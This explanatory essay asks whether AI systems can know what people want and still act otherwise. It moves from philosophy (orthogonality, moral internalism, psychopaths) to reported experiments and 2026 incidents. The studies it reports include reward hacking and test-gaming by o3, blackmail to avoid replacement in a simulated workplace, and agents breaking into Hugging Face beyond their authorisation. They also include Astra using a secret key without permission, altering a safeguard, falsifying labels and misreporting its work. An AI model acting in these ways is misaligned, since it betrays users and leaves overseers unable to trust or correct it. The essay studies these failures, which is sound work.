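Kaj Sotala, who had himself written for MIRI, reassessed the exchange in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* after long discussions with Loosemore, and he conceded a good deal. An AI that passes its programmers' tests on harder and harder requests has to draw constantly on what they probably mean. The requests might start with putting a red block on a green one or turning off the lights, then progress to writing a sonnet and explaining why "a spring day" wouldn't scan in the first line. An AI that read "make people happy" as an order for dopamine drips would have failed much earlier, perhaps by writing a sonnet when asked to move a block.

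Sotala concludes that MIRI's writers had conflated two claims. The *indifference thesis* says that an AI can harm us without hating us, because it doesn't care about something we care about. He expects most people to accept this, since builders destroy ants' nests without hostility towards ants. The *difficulty thesis* says that getting an AI to care about human values in the right way is so hard that we may fail even if we try carefully. The stories about genies and drips support the indifference thesis but give little support to the difficulty thesis. Nobody can install an English sentence as an AI's goal, and an AI that took sentences so literally would never have passed its tests.

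He still defends a weaker version of the difficulty thesis, that human values are harder to learn and internalise than most other concepts. An AI with different values might behave well in tests because it knew that people would otherwise change it. But Sotala points out that this explains only why nobody notices the wrong values, not how the AI came to have them.

### Two ways of not caring

An AI that "doesn't care" what people want can be one of two kinds. The first has the goal exactly as its developers stated it but ignores what they meant, like Bostrom's AI with the electrodes. The second acquired a different goal in training and is indifferent even to the stated one.

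Suppose the care home operator orders both machines to raise the satisfaction score, and both sedate the residents. The literal machine does it to reduce complaints, and the other does it because it has come to value quiet wards. The operator then tells both machines to forget the score and get residents talking to one another. The literal machine switches to the new goal immediately, though it may use unpleasant methods to get people talking. The machine that values quiet doesn't care about the new instruction and will follow it only while disobeying would have bad consequences for it. Better wording might have prevented the literal machine's mistake, but it would not have helped with the other machine.

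Loosemore's objection is strongest against a machine that takes an English sentence as its goal and reads it literally. Reading a sentence in a way no speaker would intend is a failure to understand language, and Sotala's tests would expose it. The objection is weaker if the goal is a number, because a system can raise a satisfaction score without misreading anything. It doesn't apply to a machine with a different goal, which may understand every instruction perfectly, just as a spy can understand the orders of an army he is trying to defeat.

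### How training can leave an AI with a different goal

Training can reward an AI only for what it does, not for why it does it, and several motives may lead to the same behaviour. For example, suppose human raters check 100 answers and reward the ones they believe, but they have the facts wrong in five cases. An AI that always gives the true answer earns 95 rewards, while one that gives whichever answer the rater believes earns all 100, so training will favour the second. If the raters had made no mistakes, both would have earned 100, and training wouldn't have favoured honesty over telling people what they believe.

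*What Values May an AI Learn?*, an introductory essay on alignment, examines this case in a simplified chatbot. One part of the chatbot models the world and the user, and another part, the *critic*, learns to predict reward and decides which answers the chatbot gives. The model already represents both the facts and the user's beliefs, because it needs both to predict the user's response. The critic could therefore learn to penalise either answers that differ from the facts or answers that differ from the user's beliefs. The two rules seem about equally complicated, but the rule about the user's beliefs predicts reward better. The finished chatbot would know the truth in all 100 cases but give a false answer in five.

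Current language models don't work this way, as the essay makes clear. They have no separate critic, and they start by learning from human reasoning in text, which probably helps explain why they are mostly nice. But the example shows that a system can know what people want and still aim for something else, even if no one gave it a bad instruction. Small, predictable errors in the feedback are enough to cause this, as is feedback that covers too few kinds of situation.

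The agent in the coin experiment ran to the usual spot because its training had covered too few situations. Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind reported a more telling case in 2022. Their agent moved around a simulated landscape and had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. In training, another player visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced that player with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the new player from one wrong sphere to the next, even though it could observe the penalties.

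Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that only happened to fit the old one. Throughout training, visiting the spheres in the right order and following the other player had earned the same reward. The agent was simple and knew nothing about what its designers wanted, so this example can't show that a system might understand the right goal and pursue another, but it does show that a trained system can receive information that it is failing without changing its goal. Language models provide richer and more disputed cases.

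Sotala suggests that some people's good behaviour is also insecure, because it depends on others rewarding decency and punishing its absence. They might act quite differently if nobody could hold them to account. An AI might similarly learn that it benefits from behaving well while people supervise it. Sotala adds that we wouldn't want an AI to treat every value it learned as an end in itself. People have changed property rights several times, for instance when aeroplanes began flying over private land, and an AI that regarded the old rules as sacred would have hindered those changes. But an AI that treats its values as means to something else may drop the ones we hoped it would keep.

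The AI researcher Ben Goertzel is more hopeful. He thinks an AI will very probably come to act on human values if people teach it those values consistently, both in the abstract and through real interactions with people, as it grows from below human intelligence to human level. He assumes the AI has little computing power beyond what it needs to do what its teachers ask. This matters, presumably because pretending takes more thought than being sincere. The assumption also limits his claim to AIs that have not yet gone far beyond their teachers.

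### Contraception and evolution

Contraception is the best-known example of people caring about something other than what evolution selected them for. People know that sex evolved to be enjoyable because it led to descendants, but few conclude that they should give up contraception.

The comparison with AI training has limits. Evolution has no intentions, so a couple who use a condom aren't ignoring anyone's wishes. Evolution also didn't watch people and correct them when they strayed, as developers do with AI. And for nearly all of human history nobody had the concept of a gene, so selection couldn't have produced people with the explicit goal of spreading their genes. A language model, by contrast, has a concept of what people want before post-training begins. The example shows that understanding where your motives came from need not change them, but it doesn't show how often training will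 give an AI the wrong motives.

### Reason, desire and the orthogonality thesis

The philosophical form of the question goes back to David Hume, who argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that reason alone never moves anyone to act. You can use reason to work out that the building is on fire and where the exit is, but you run because you want to live. Hume accepted that it therefore isn't contrary to reason "to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". A person with that preference needn't have made any error of fact or logic.

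Bostrom (2012) applies a similar idea to AI in *The Superintelligent Will*. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants. By intelligence, he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. A highly intelligent AI could therefore care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular beach. Bostrom allows some exceptions. For example, a very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to become stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

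If Hume was right, the thesis is easy to defend, because no belief an intelligent AI acquired would motivate it by itself. But Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. An AI's existing desires could be strong enough to override any beliefs that did motivate it. A highly intelligent AI might not acquire those beliefs at all. Or someone might build a powerful planner so unlike us that it had nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires.

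Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality in the richer sense that includes having reasonable preferences. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild discomfort next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but says the man could still be extremely good at getting what he wants, and that this ability would make an AI dangerous.

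The thesis is about what is possible. Bostrom notes that it doesn't establish how easy it would be to give a superintelligence any particular goal, and it doesn't imply that a harmful goal is likely. It is a reply to people who expect intelligence to guarantee kindness. Showing that a given way of building AI will probably go wrong also requires an argument about that method, such as the argument about raters who make mistakes.

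### Must a moral judgement motivate?

Many philosophers have found Hume's picture too simple for morality. If somebody sincerely says that cruelty to animals is wrong and then torments a cat without reluctance, we may suspect that they didn't mean it. *Internalists* think that anyone who really judges an act to be wrong necessarily has some motivation not to do it. *Externalists* think that the motivation comes from something other than the judgment, such as a desire to be a good person, which most people have but someone could lack. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2009 survey of professional philosophers, about 35 per cent favoured internalism, 30 per cent favoured externalism, and the rest gave some other answer.

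The argument centres on the *amoralist*, an imaginary person who makes moral judgements as well as anyone but is completely unmoved by them. Externalists such as David Brink say we can imagine such a person without contradiction. One internalist reply, which goes back to R. M. Hare, is that the amoralist uses "wrong" to mean only what other people call wrong. Michael Smith defends a more moderate internalism, in which a moral judgement motivates you unless you are irrational in some way. He points out that when people change their minds about a moral question, their motivation usually changes too. If an argument convinces you that you should vote for the other party because its policies are more just, you normally become inclined to vote for it. Smith thinks externalists can explain this only by saying that good people have a general desire to do whatever is right, whereas he thinks good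 people care about their children, their friends and fairness itself.

None of these positions implies that an AI that knows what people want will be motivated to provide it. Internalism concerns an agent's own moral judgements. "The residents want to choose their own bedtimes" is a claim about the residents, and a burglar can believe that a family wants to keep its silver without being motivated to leave it. An internalist would expect the AI to be motivated only if it also judged that it *ought* to respect what the residents want. Even then, other aims might outweigh that motivation. If Smith is right that an agent unmoved by its own moral judgement must be irrational, the AI could be irrational in this way and still plan extremely well.

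### What psychopaths know

Psychopaths might be real amoralists. Psychologists use the term "psychopath" for people who show little empathy or remorse, behave impulsively and often manipulate others. If psychopaths judge right and wrong normally and harm people anyway, they know what is right without being motivated to do it.

An early study suggested that psychopaths don't make normal moral judgments. In 1995 James Blair interviewed ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in secure hospitals in Britain. He asked about acts that hurt somebody, such as hitting, and acts that only break a convention, such as talking in class. Most people, including young children, say that if the teacher allowed both, talking would be fine but hitting would still be wrong. The psychopaths didn't draw this distinction. Surprisingly, they rated the broken conventions as seriously as the harms, rather than dismissing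 both, perhaps to convince the staff that they had reformed.

In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser gave moral dilemmas to psychopathic offenders, other offenders and people with no criminal record. All three groups judged harm through direct physical contact less acceptable than harm at a distance, and the psychopaths' verdicts resembled those of the other groups. The researchers concluded that psychopaths understand morality but that this understanding doesn't govern what they do. However, the study included fewer than twenty psychopaths, and failing to find a difference in so small a group is weak evidence that none exists.

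In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl took up Blair's question again, using a better method with 109 prisoners. They told the prisoners in advance that half the acts on the list were ones most people would consider wrong even if no rule forbade them, so prisoners could no longer make themselves look good by calling everything wrong. Overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how well the prisoners sorted the acts, though some components, including a lack of emotional response, were associated with slightly worse sorting. In 2018 Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld combined the available studies and found a small but real relation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement.

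The difference in judgement seems much too small to explain the difference in behaviour, so the popular summary is roughly right. But the same evidence suggests that knowing and caring aren't completely separate in humans. Sotala describes someone high on the psychopathy scale who believed until quite late in life that crying was a deliberate tactic for winning sympathy, and learned otherwise only when a hurt partner wept in their arms. Until then, this person was an example of not understanding, but they were charming and socially successful, and nobody could have told from their manners. They say they now understand other people's feelings well, by working them out rather than sharing them. A lack of feeling delayed their understanding but didn't prevent it, and the same might happen with a capable AI.

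### Would a superintelligence reason its way to ethics?

Petersen's *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) gives the most detailed argument that intelligence might make an AI ethical. Petersen starts from the premise that any complicated goal is hard to write down. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or whether a clip counts if it is 20 nanometres long or if nobody is left with any paper to clip. Programmers can't settle all such questions in advance, so the AI will have to learn what its final goal is.

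Hume's view makes it look impossible for an AI to learn better final goals. To learn that one goal is better than another, the AI needs a standard, and if that standard is a goal, it was the real final goal all along. Without a standard, a change of goal is arbitrary and the AI hasn't learned anything. Petersen thinks such learning is possible. When Scrooge comes to prefer company to money, he seems to have improved his final goals rather than swapped them at random. Petersen suggests that the standard in such cases is *coherence*, or how well all of an agent's beliefs and aims fit together. Coherence can guide reasoning, but it is too formal to count as a goal.

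Petersen then extends coherence beyond a single self. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic, but she knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen takes this to show that coherent planning requires some cooperation with your future selves. For software that can copy and modify itself, there is no sharp line between a future self, a copy and a descendant. He argues that such an AI will expect its descendants to carry on its purposes, and so will see itself as carrying on the purposes of the humans who made it. It can work out that they wanted paperclips for holding paper together, and it will make useful ones. Those humans' goals are in turn connected to other people's, and Petersen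 thinks that reasoning that tries to reconcile everyone's goals is very close to ethics.

He gives this only about a 30 per cent chance of being right, because it depends on several plausible claims all being true. (Six independent claims, each about 82 per cent likely, would give that total.) He also admits that it fails for a goal simple enough to specify completely, such as making as many objects as possible of one exact shape and alloy. The philosopher Allan Gibbard has objected to a related view, arguing that a perfectly coherent Caligula could aim to maximise suffering.

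The weakest step in Petersen's argument is probably the one from the AI back to its makers. An agent has a reason to want its successors to share its goals, but that doesn't mean it has a reason to adopt its predecessors' goals. Most of us want our children to share some of our values without feeling bound by our great-grandparents' values. Petersen also assumes that the AI chooses its final goals by reasoning about them. But training can change a system's goals without giving it any reason for the change, a possibility he sets aside as arbitrary.

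Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon reach a similar conclusion from the definition of superintelligence. As Bostrom defines it, a superintelligence greatly exceeds humans in virtually every domain of interest, and ethics is surely one of them. Müller and Cannon consider a superintelligent AI whose goal is to win at Go. People who fear such an AI expect it to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, and that it might win more often if it killed everybody. Müller and Cannon ask why it would think of all this but never think that killing everybody would be bad. They suspect that the usual argument for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses, a broad one in the claim that AI will surpass us and a narrow one in the claim that any intelligence can go with any goal.

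Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the AI can consider the thought that killing everybody is bad, but the question is whether it would accept that thought and act on it. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the thought is false, and a superintelligence should be good at rejecting falsehoods. If "bad" means "breaks the Ten Commandments" or "reduces the balance of pleasure over suffering", the AI can agree that killing everybody is bad in that sense and still have no interest in the fact.

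Häggström also doesn't expect reflection to change an AI's goal very often. A paperclip maximiser that wondered whether to protect ecosystems instead would, like the mind without boredom, judge the change by its present goal. He allows for exceptions. If a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser changed its goal, and promised 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it did, the maximiser would agree for the sake of the paperclips. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an AI couldn't see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that if it did, paperclips had never been its final goal. He later conceded that this answer is somewhat circular, because he had assumed that an AI can have a fixed final goal of that kind.

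Häggström says a superintelligence could still be forced to act morally, but only if three disputed claims are all true: an objectively correct morality exists, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and knowing it compels the agent to act on it. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. The third claim is stronger than what most internalists believe, which is usually only that a moral judgement provides some motivation. Häggström is sceptical of the combination but doesn't rule it out, and he thinks this uncertainty should lower our estimate of the danger, but not to zero.

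People might not be safe even if all three claims were true. Suppose the correct morality required everyone to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so an AI that followed this morality would have a reason to replace us with something that felt more pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom has suggested a compromise in which the AI converts almost the whole reachable universe to pleasure and leaves us the Milky Way. But an AI that followed only the correct morality would have no reason to accept this compromise. It would give people what they want only when that was also right.

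## Do present AI systems know what people want and do something else?

Bostrom's AI with the electrodes exists only in a thought experiment, but researchers can test a language model. They can ask it what somebody wants, then give it the means to act and watch what it does. By 2026 several groups had done this, and some models had also acted against people's wishes outside the laboratory.

### How to tell the failures apart

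Suppose we want to know why the care home AI sedates residents. We show one copy of the system the home's records and ask whether the residents, their families and the operator would want the residents sedated. We then give another copy the same records, control of the medication and the order to raise the satisfaction score. Separate copies are better because the question might remind the system of an objection it would otherwise have overlooked.

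Next, we change how the system is scored but keep the facts about the residents the same. In one version of the test, sedating residents raises the score. In the other, sleeping residents don't count toward the score. Suppose the AI's answer in 98 of 100 trials is that the residents would object. If it sedates them in 40 of 100 trials when this raises the score, but in only 2 of 100 when it doesn't, ignorance is a poor explanation for the sedation. We can also keep the scoring the same and give the system more information about what people want.

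| Failure | Answers about what people want | Actions | Effect of explaining what people want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomprehension | Wrong throughout | Right only by luck | Small, because the system can't use the explanation |
| Partial understanding | Right in ordinary cases, wrong at the edges | Consistent with the answers, including the wrong ones | Large |
| Knowledge without motivation | Right | Contrary to the answers when something else pays better | Small, because the system already knew |

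The middle row describes an AI whose knowledge is incomplete. An AI whose goal leaves out a value will behave like the one in the bottom row whenever a choice involves that value.

Some experiments build the conflict into the task. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reviews an earlier one, ImpossibleBench, which gives coding *agents* (AI systems that use tools and work through many steps) a written specification and a set of tests that contradict it. An agent can pass every test only by breaking a rule it has read.

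Researchers also look for evidence of what a system knew when it acted. Many current models write working notes, called a *chain of thought*, before they do anything. If a model writes that the user wouldn't want a plan and then carries it out anyway, it had the relevant knowledge when it acted. The notes may be incomplete, and measurements of a network's internal activity could in principle reveal what they omit. So far, though, these measurements are better at showing which models have learned to cheat than what those models know while cheating. For example, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that versions of GPT-4o trained on examples of cheating had more activity in one internal feature than versions without that training.

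### Cheating on programming tasks

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a measure in a way its designers didn't want. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, describes many cases involving OpenAI's model o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, o3 had to write a program that did a calculation quickly. The program instead found the correct answer, which the scoring software had already worked out, and returned it. The program also interfered with the timing so that the work seemed to take almost no time. In another task, o3 changed what "equal" meant so that any answer would match the correct one.

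After o3 had produced the first of these plans, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention. It answered "no" every time. METR then tested various added instructions on a different task, running each version of the prompt 20 times and counting how often o3's first response contained a plan to cheat. Telling o3 to solve the task the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and most runs still contained such a plan. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of the 20 runs.

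These results match the bottom row of the table. METR contrasts them with an older AI that scored points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners in a way its designers hadn't intended. That AI had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant the game to work, so it couldn't have known it was cheating.

The evidence about o3 is less uniform than the ten answers suggest. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its shortcuts were what the user wanted, which looks like a mistake about the user's intention. METR left one task out of its count because the models might have forgotten an instruction about which operations they could use. METR also accepts that a model might treat its tests as a game in which finding a loophole is part of the challenge. The prompt about helping scientists was supposed to exclude this possibility, but METR expects o3 could tell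 the scenario was contrived. METR therefore can't rule out that o3 would behave differently if it believed the stakes were real.

Asking a model about its plan afterwards is also weak evidence, because the model can infer from the question that something is wrong. Reasoning it wrote before acting is better evidence. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, players move discs between pegs and must never put a larger disc on a smaller one. A child who knows this rule may still break it by accident, and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) uses this comparison to ask whether models' cheating is accidental too. In the reasoning it presents, models acknowledged the rules before breaking them and dismissed legitimate alternatives. Once a model had cheated in a run, it almost always did so again. The acknowledgement is stronger evidence against accident than the repetition, because a model that had misread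 the rule would also keep breaking it.

METR thinks o3 learned in training that such shortcuts earned reward, and carried the habit over to tasks that looked similar. The model received no reward for its scores in METR's tests, and its cheating doesn't mean that it wanted a high score in the way a student might. How often it cheated depended heavily on the task. METR found cheating in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, one of its collections of tasks, but cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, where the model could see the whole scoring program. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that seeing the program made cheating easier and exposed the model to the idea, though the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder.

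People who attempted METR's tasks could earn money for high scores, and METR knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. The human participants had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

Knowing how a scoring system works doesn't always lead a model to exploit it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measured knowledge and exploitation separately in small models doing coding tasks. Visible cheating appeared only in models that had a measurable grasp of how the evaluator worked. But Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had the best grasp in one comparison (0.82), cheated less often (0.48) than the other models with similar post-training. The paper attributes this to the model's safety training, which it says partly suppressed the cheating without removing the knowledge. If so, some good behaviour in current models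 depends on what post-training taught them to do with their knowledge rather than on how much they know.

### Stated values and choices

People who say they value their health often take the lift instead of the stairs. Economists call what people say they prefer their *stated preferences*, and what their choices imply they prefer their *revealed preferences*. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the general principles they endorse with the choices they make in detailed scenarios.

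Other studies have found large gaps. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) tested six models on statements of their values and on actions that expressed or went against those values, across a range of cultures and social topics. The actions often didn't match the statements, and the size of the gap varied with the value, culture and topic. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) had models state their values, reason about a situation and then write what somebody would say in it, using 4,941 scenarios from five areas of life. The dialogue often conflicted with the stated values, even when the model had reasoned about them explicitly. The researchers call this "pseudo-deliberation" because the reasoning looks principled but doesn't govern the dialogue.

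These studies are weaker evidence that models know what people want but aren't motivated to do it than they first appear, because they compare a model's conduct with the values it professes rather than with what it knows a particular person wants. A model might endorse both honesty and kindness, then have to choose between them when a friend asks about an awful haircut. Whichever it chose, a researcher could record a gap between its action and one of its values. Writing dialogue is also an unusual action to judge a model by, since writers can give characters words they would never use themselves.

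The gap between a model's stated and revealed preferences may also depend on how researchers question the model, which *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines. If changing the format makes the gap grow or shrink, we can't attribute the whole gap to the model's motives.

One remedy is to make models do the tasks they choose. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) did this with twenty models from ten providers, and in some trials the choice was between a short and a long version of the same task. All twenty models had similar preferences among questions and among occupational tasks, and for questions they leaned towards explaining concepts and troubleshooting. This suggests that models have at least some consistent tendencies of their own. It doesn't show that those tendencies conflict with what users want, and a preference for explaining things seems harmless. To test for a conflict, a study would need to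 offer a task that the model liked and its user plainly didn't want.

### Chatbots that encourage delusions

Yudkowsky and Soares give a blunter example in "What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?", from *If Anyone Builds It*. They complain that ChatGPT says nobody should egg on psychotic people, "and then eggs them on", but they give no figures for how often this happens.

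Training is a plausible reason, since feedback can reward a model for telling people what they already believe. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering.

But the good advice and the bad conduct occur in different circumstances. Someone who asks how to treat a psychotic friend has already identified the problem. A user who has spent three weeks telling a chatbot about secret messages in radio static hasn't mentioned psychosis, and the chatbot may not have recognised it, which would be a failure of understanding. To test this, researchers could give the whole conversation to a fresh copy of the model and ask what the user needed. If the copy also missed the problem, we wouldn't need to assume that the original was ignoring what it knew.

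Yudkowsky and Soares offer a third explanation, that a language model moves easily between personas. The persona that answers a question about mental health may differ from the one that keeps a lonely user company, and neither necessarily represents what "the model" cares about. They think the important question is what drives the machinery that selects the persona. On this account, the gap between knowing and acting is real, but the phrase "knows and doesn't care" may be misleading because it suggests that a single agent is present in both conversations.

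### Blackmail in a simulated workplace

In the best-known experiment on this subject, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues worked with Anthropic to give models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model read that the company was about to replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Models from several developers threatened to reveal the affair. In some runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that blackmail was unethical, then sent the threat.

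Role-play might explain why a model writes out the objection to an action and then takes the action anyway, which a failure to understand the objection can't explain. The scenario put an affair, a deadline and a threatened machine into a handful of emails, and the next step in that plot is predictable from thrillers. A model that learned from fiction may have continued the story in the most natural way. If so, the result is weak evidence of what the model would do in an ordinary office, where most emails are routine.

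The models may also have realised that they were being tested. Lynch's team found that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail much more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was a test. This makes it harder to argue that the model misbehaved only because it thought nothing was at stake. However, the comparison relies on what the model wrote about its own beliefs, and the runs in which it suspected a test may have differed in other ways.

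Role-play does little to reduce the safety concern, since a model playing a blackmailer with a real email account would send a real threat. Whether the model was role-playing matters more for working out which failure occurred. If the story supplied the motive, the experiment shows that a model's ethical knowledge doesn't reliably stop it from playing a harmful part, but not that the model has a lasting wish to avoid replacement. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* lists this study alongside others on deception and cheating, and concludes that researchers still have no theory of when and why such behaviour occurs.

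### What the 2026 incidents suggest about motives

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No researcher had written a scenario to tempt them into it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the agents' chains of thought and other records. Most of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release.

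METR used an AI tool to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack when it was busiest. Agents could have more than one reason. The tool classified 97 as seeking access to the test's scoring system or information about it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as trying to help the other agents. METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail.

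The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no agents that had decided the attack was an intended part of their task, though it checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this. Ethical doubts occasionally changed what an agent did. One refused to take part, and another blocked a plan to email a researcher for access to data. More often, agents noted the problem and continued. One reasoned that its task was impossible and that its peers were doing the same thing. Only three to six agents considered telling a human about the misconduct, and none did.

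Ordinary error explains some of this. The agents wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had reached their answers, and they put enormous effort into deceptions meant to pass this check, which OpenAI hadn't switched on. But error doesn't explain their central choice, the decision to attack, because they weren't mistaken about whether anyone had authorised it.

The agents' circumstances also encouraged cheating. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be broken into in the required way, and METR says the agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually received one of these impossible tasks by accident. Agents also received requests from other agents and may have mistaken them for instructions. One researcher told METR that training had taught the model to collaborate with other agents in some situations. A person under similar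 pressure might also cheat, but the pressure doesn't explain why the agents' own objections had so little effect.

The agents' behavior is hard to explain by a single goal. Some ruined their own chance of passing to get information for the rest, which an agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't do. They seem to have had several learned tendencies, including finishing the task, getting round obstacles and helping collaborators. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, writes in a summary with the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They targeted the scoring system. This resembles Sotala's indifference thesis more than any story about hostile machines.

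METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated for the "motives" behind them.

### When the instructions are unclear

In 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but it didn't specify how they could use the open internet. UK AISI considers this omission a possible contributing cause.

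OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later experiment that tested that explanation by changing the wording of the instructions. UK AISI put Astra, then OpenAI's newest released model, into simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to be available by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent). When they ruled it out more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500 (0.4 per cent). By contrast, telling o3 not to cheat had made almost no difference.

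Partial understanding explains much of this behaviour, but not all of it. Astra apparently treated silence as permission and changed course once it knew better. But in a subset of runs that were more likely to provoke the behaviour, Astra considered the limits of the task in its reasoning every time and still often went beyond them. It frequently asked for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages, which in some cases it had recognised as automated. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra sometimes judged an action to be out of bounds and then justified it as harmless or not explicitly forbidden, and an agent that looks for a gap in a rule's wording usually has some idea of what the rule is for.

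Eastern Eye also reports that Astra completed a simulated attack of this kind in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, which UK AISI had tested less. The more capable models completed attacks more often, but greater skill would raise this rate even if the models were equally willing to try.

Astra's awareness of being tested is a serious alternative explanation for its behavior. It often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only targets that it rightly believed were fake, the results are much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. UK AISI doesn't yet know how much this influenced Astra. It also notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before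 overstepping their limits. Such a model may sincerely believe its targets are simulated and still do real damage.

In another experiment in the system card, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, gave models a simulated research task that involved labelling data. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs. The earlier rate would have produced about 34, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. An AI wholly indifferent to the harm wouldn't have changed its behaviour. The explanation may have given Astra a reason it lacked or reminded it of something it already knew. It may also have made the task look more like a test of honesty.

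### How often models do what people intend

Researchers design most of these experiments to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. For a better estimate, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to AI agents and simulated how Astra would have handled the next step. Another model checked the results and flagged 34 cases of serious misconduct, meaning something a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. GPT-5.6 Sol had 73 such cases on the same tasks. Minor problems, such as overstating how much of the work was complete, occurred in 13.6 per cent of Astra's tasks.

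In one serious case, a user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret key from the service's settings and used it to read messages on Slack, the workplace chat program, without asking permission. In another, the user wanted an urgent change deployed, and Astra altered a safeguard that was blocking it. OpenAI attributes most misconduct in coding to a mixture of the models' overeagerness to finish the task and their assumption that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. The eagerness resembles knowing what people want and not acting on it, while the assumption resembles understanding it only partly, and a single case may involve both.

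OpenAI's tests in simulated workplaces help to distinguish between a model that doesn't know what people want and one that knows but does something else. The tasks involved ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. Researchers ran them with and without a policy that told the model when to stop and ask the user. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, 18.8 per cent of the time without the policy and 8.0 per cent with it. Its rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent. Much of Sol's bad behaviour therefore came from not knowing, or not considering, when people would want it to ask. Astra's rate of unintended outcomes was only 3.4 per cent without the policy and 3.0 per cent with it, so missing instructions explain much less of its bad behaviour.

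OpenAI produced these figures for its own product, and its checks may have missed some misconduct. The checking model judged the coding tasks by reading the chain of thought, where OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to include incriminating information. Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6 per cent of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had voiced such a suspicion. Serious cases were rare, but at Astra's rate a million similar tasks would include about 630 of them.

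The next version didn't continue the improvement. In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, it continued without checking whether it had permission, and it gave inaccurate accounts of its actions more often than its predecessor.

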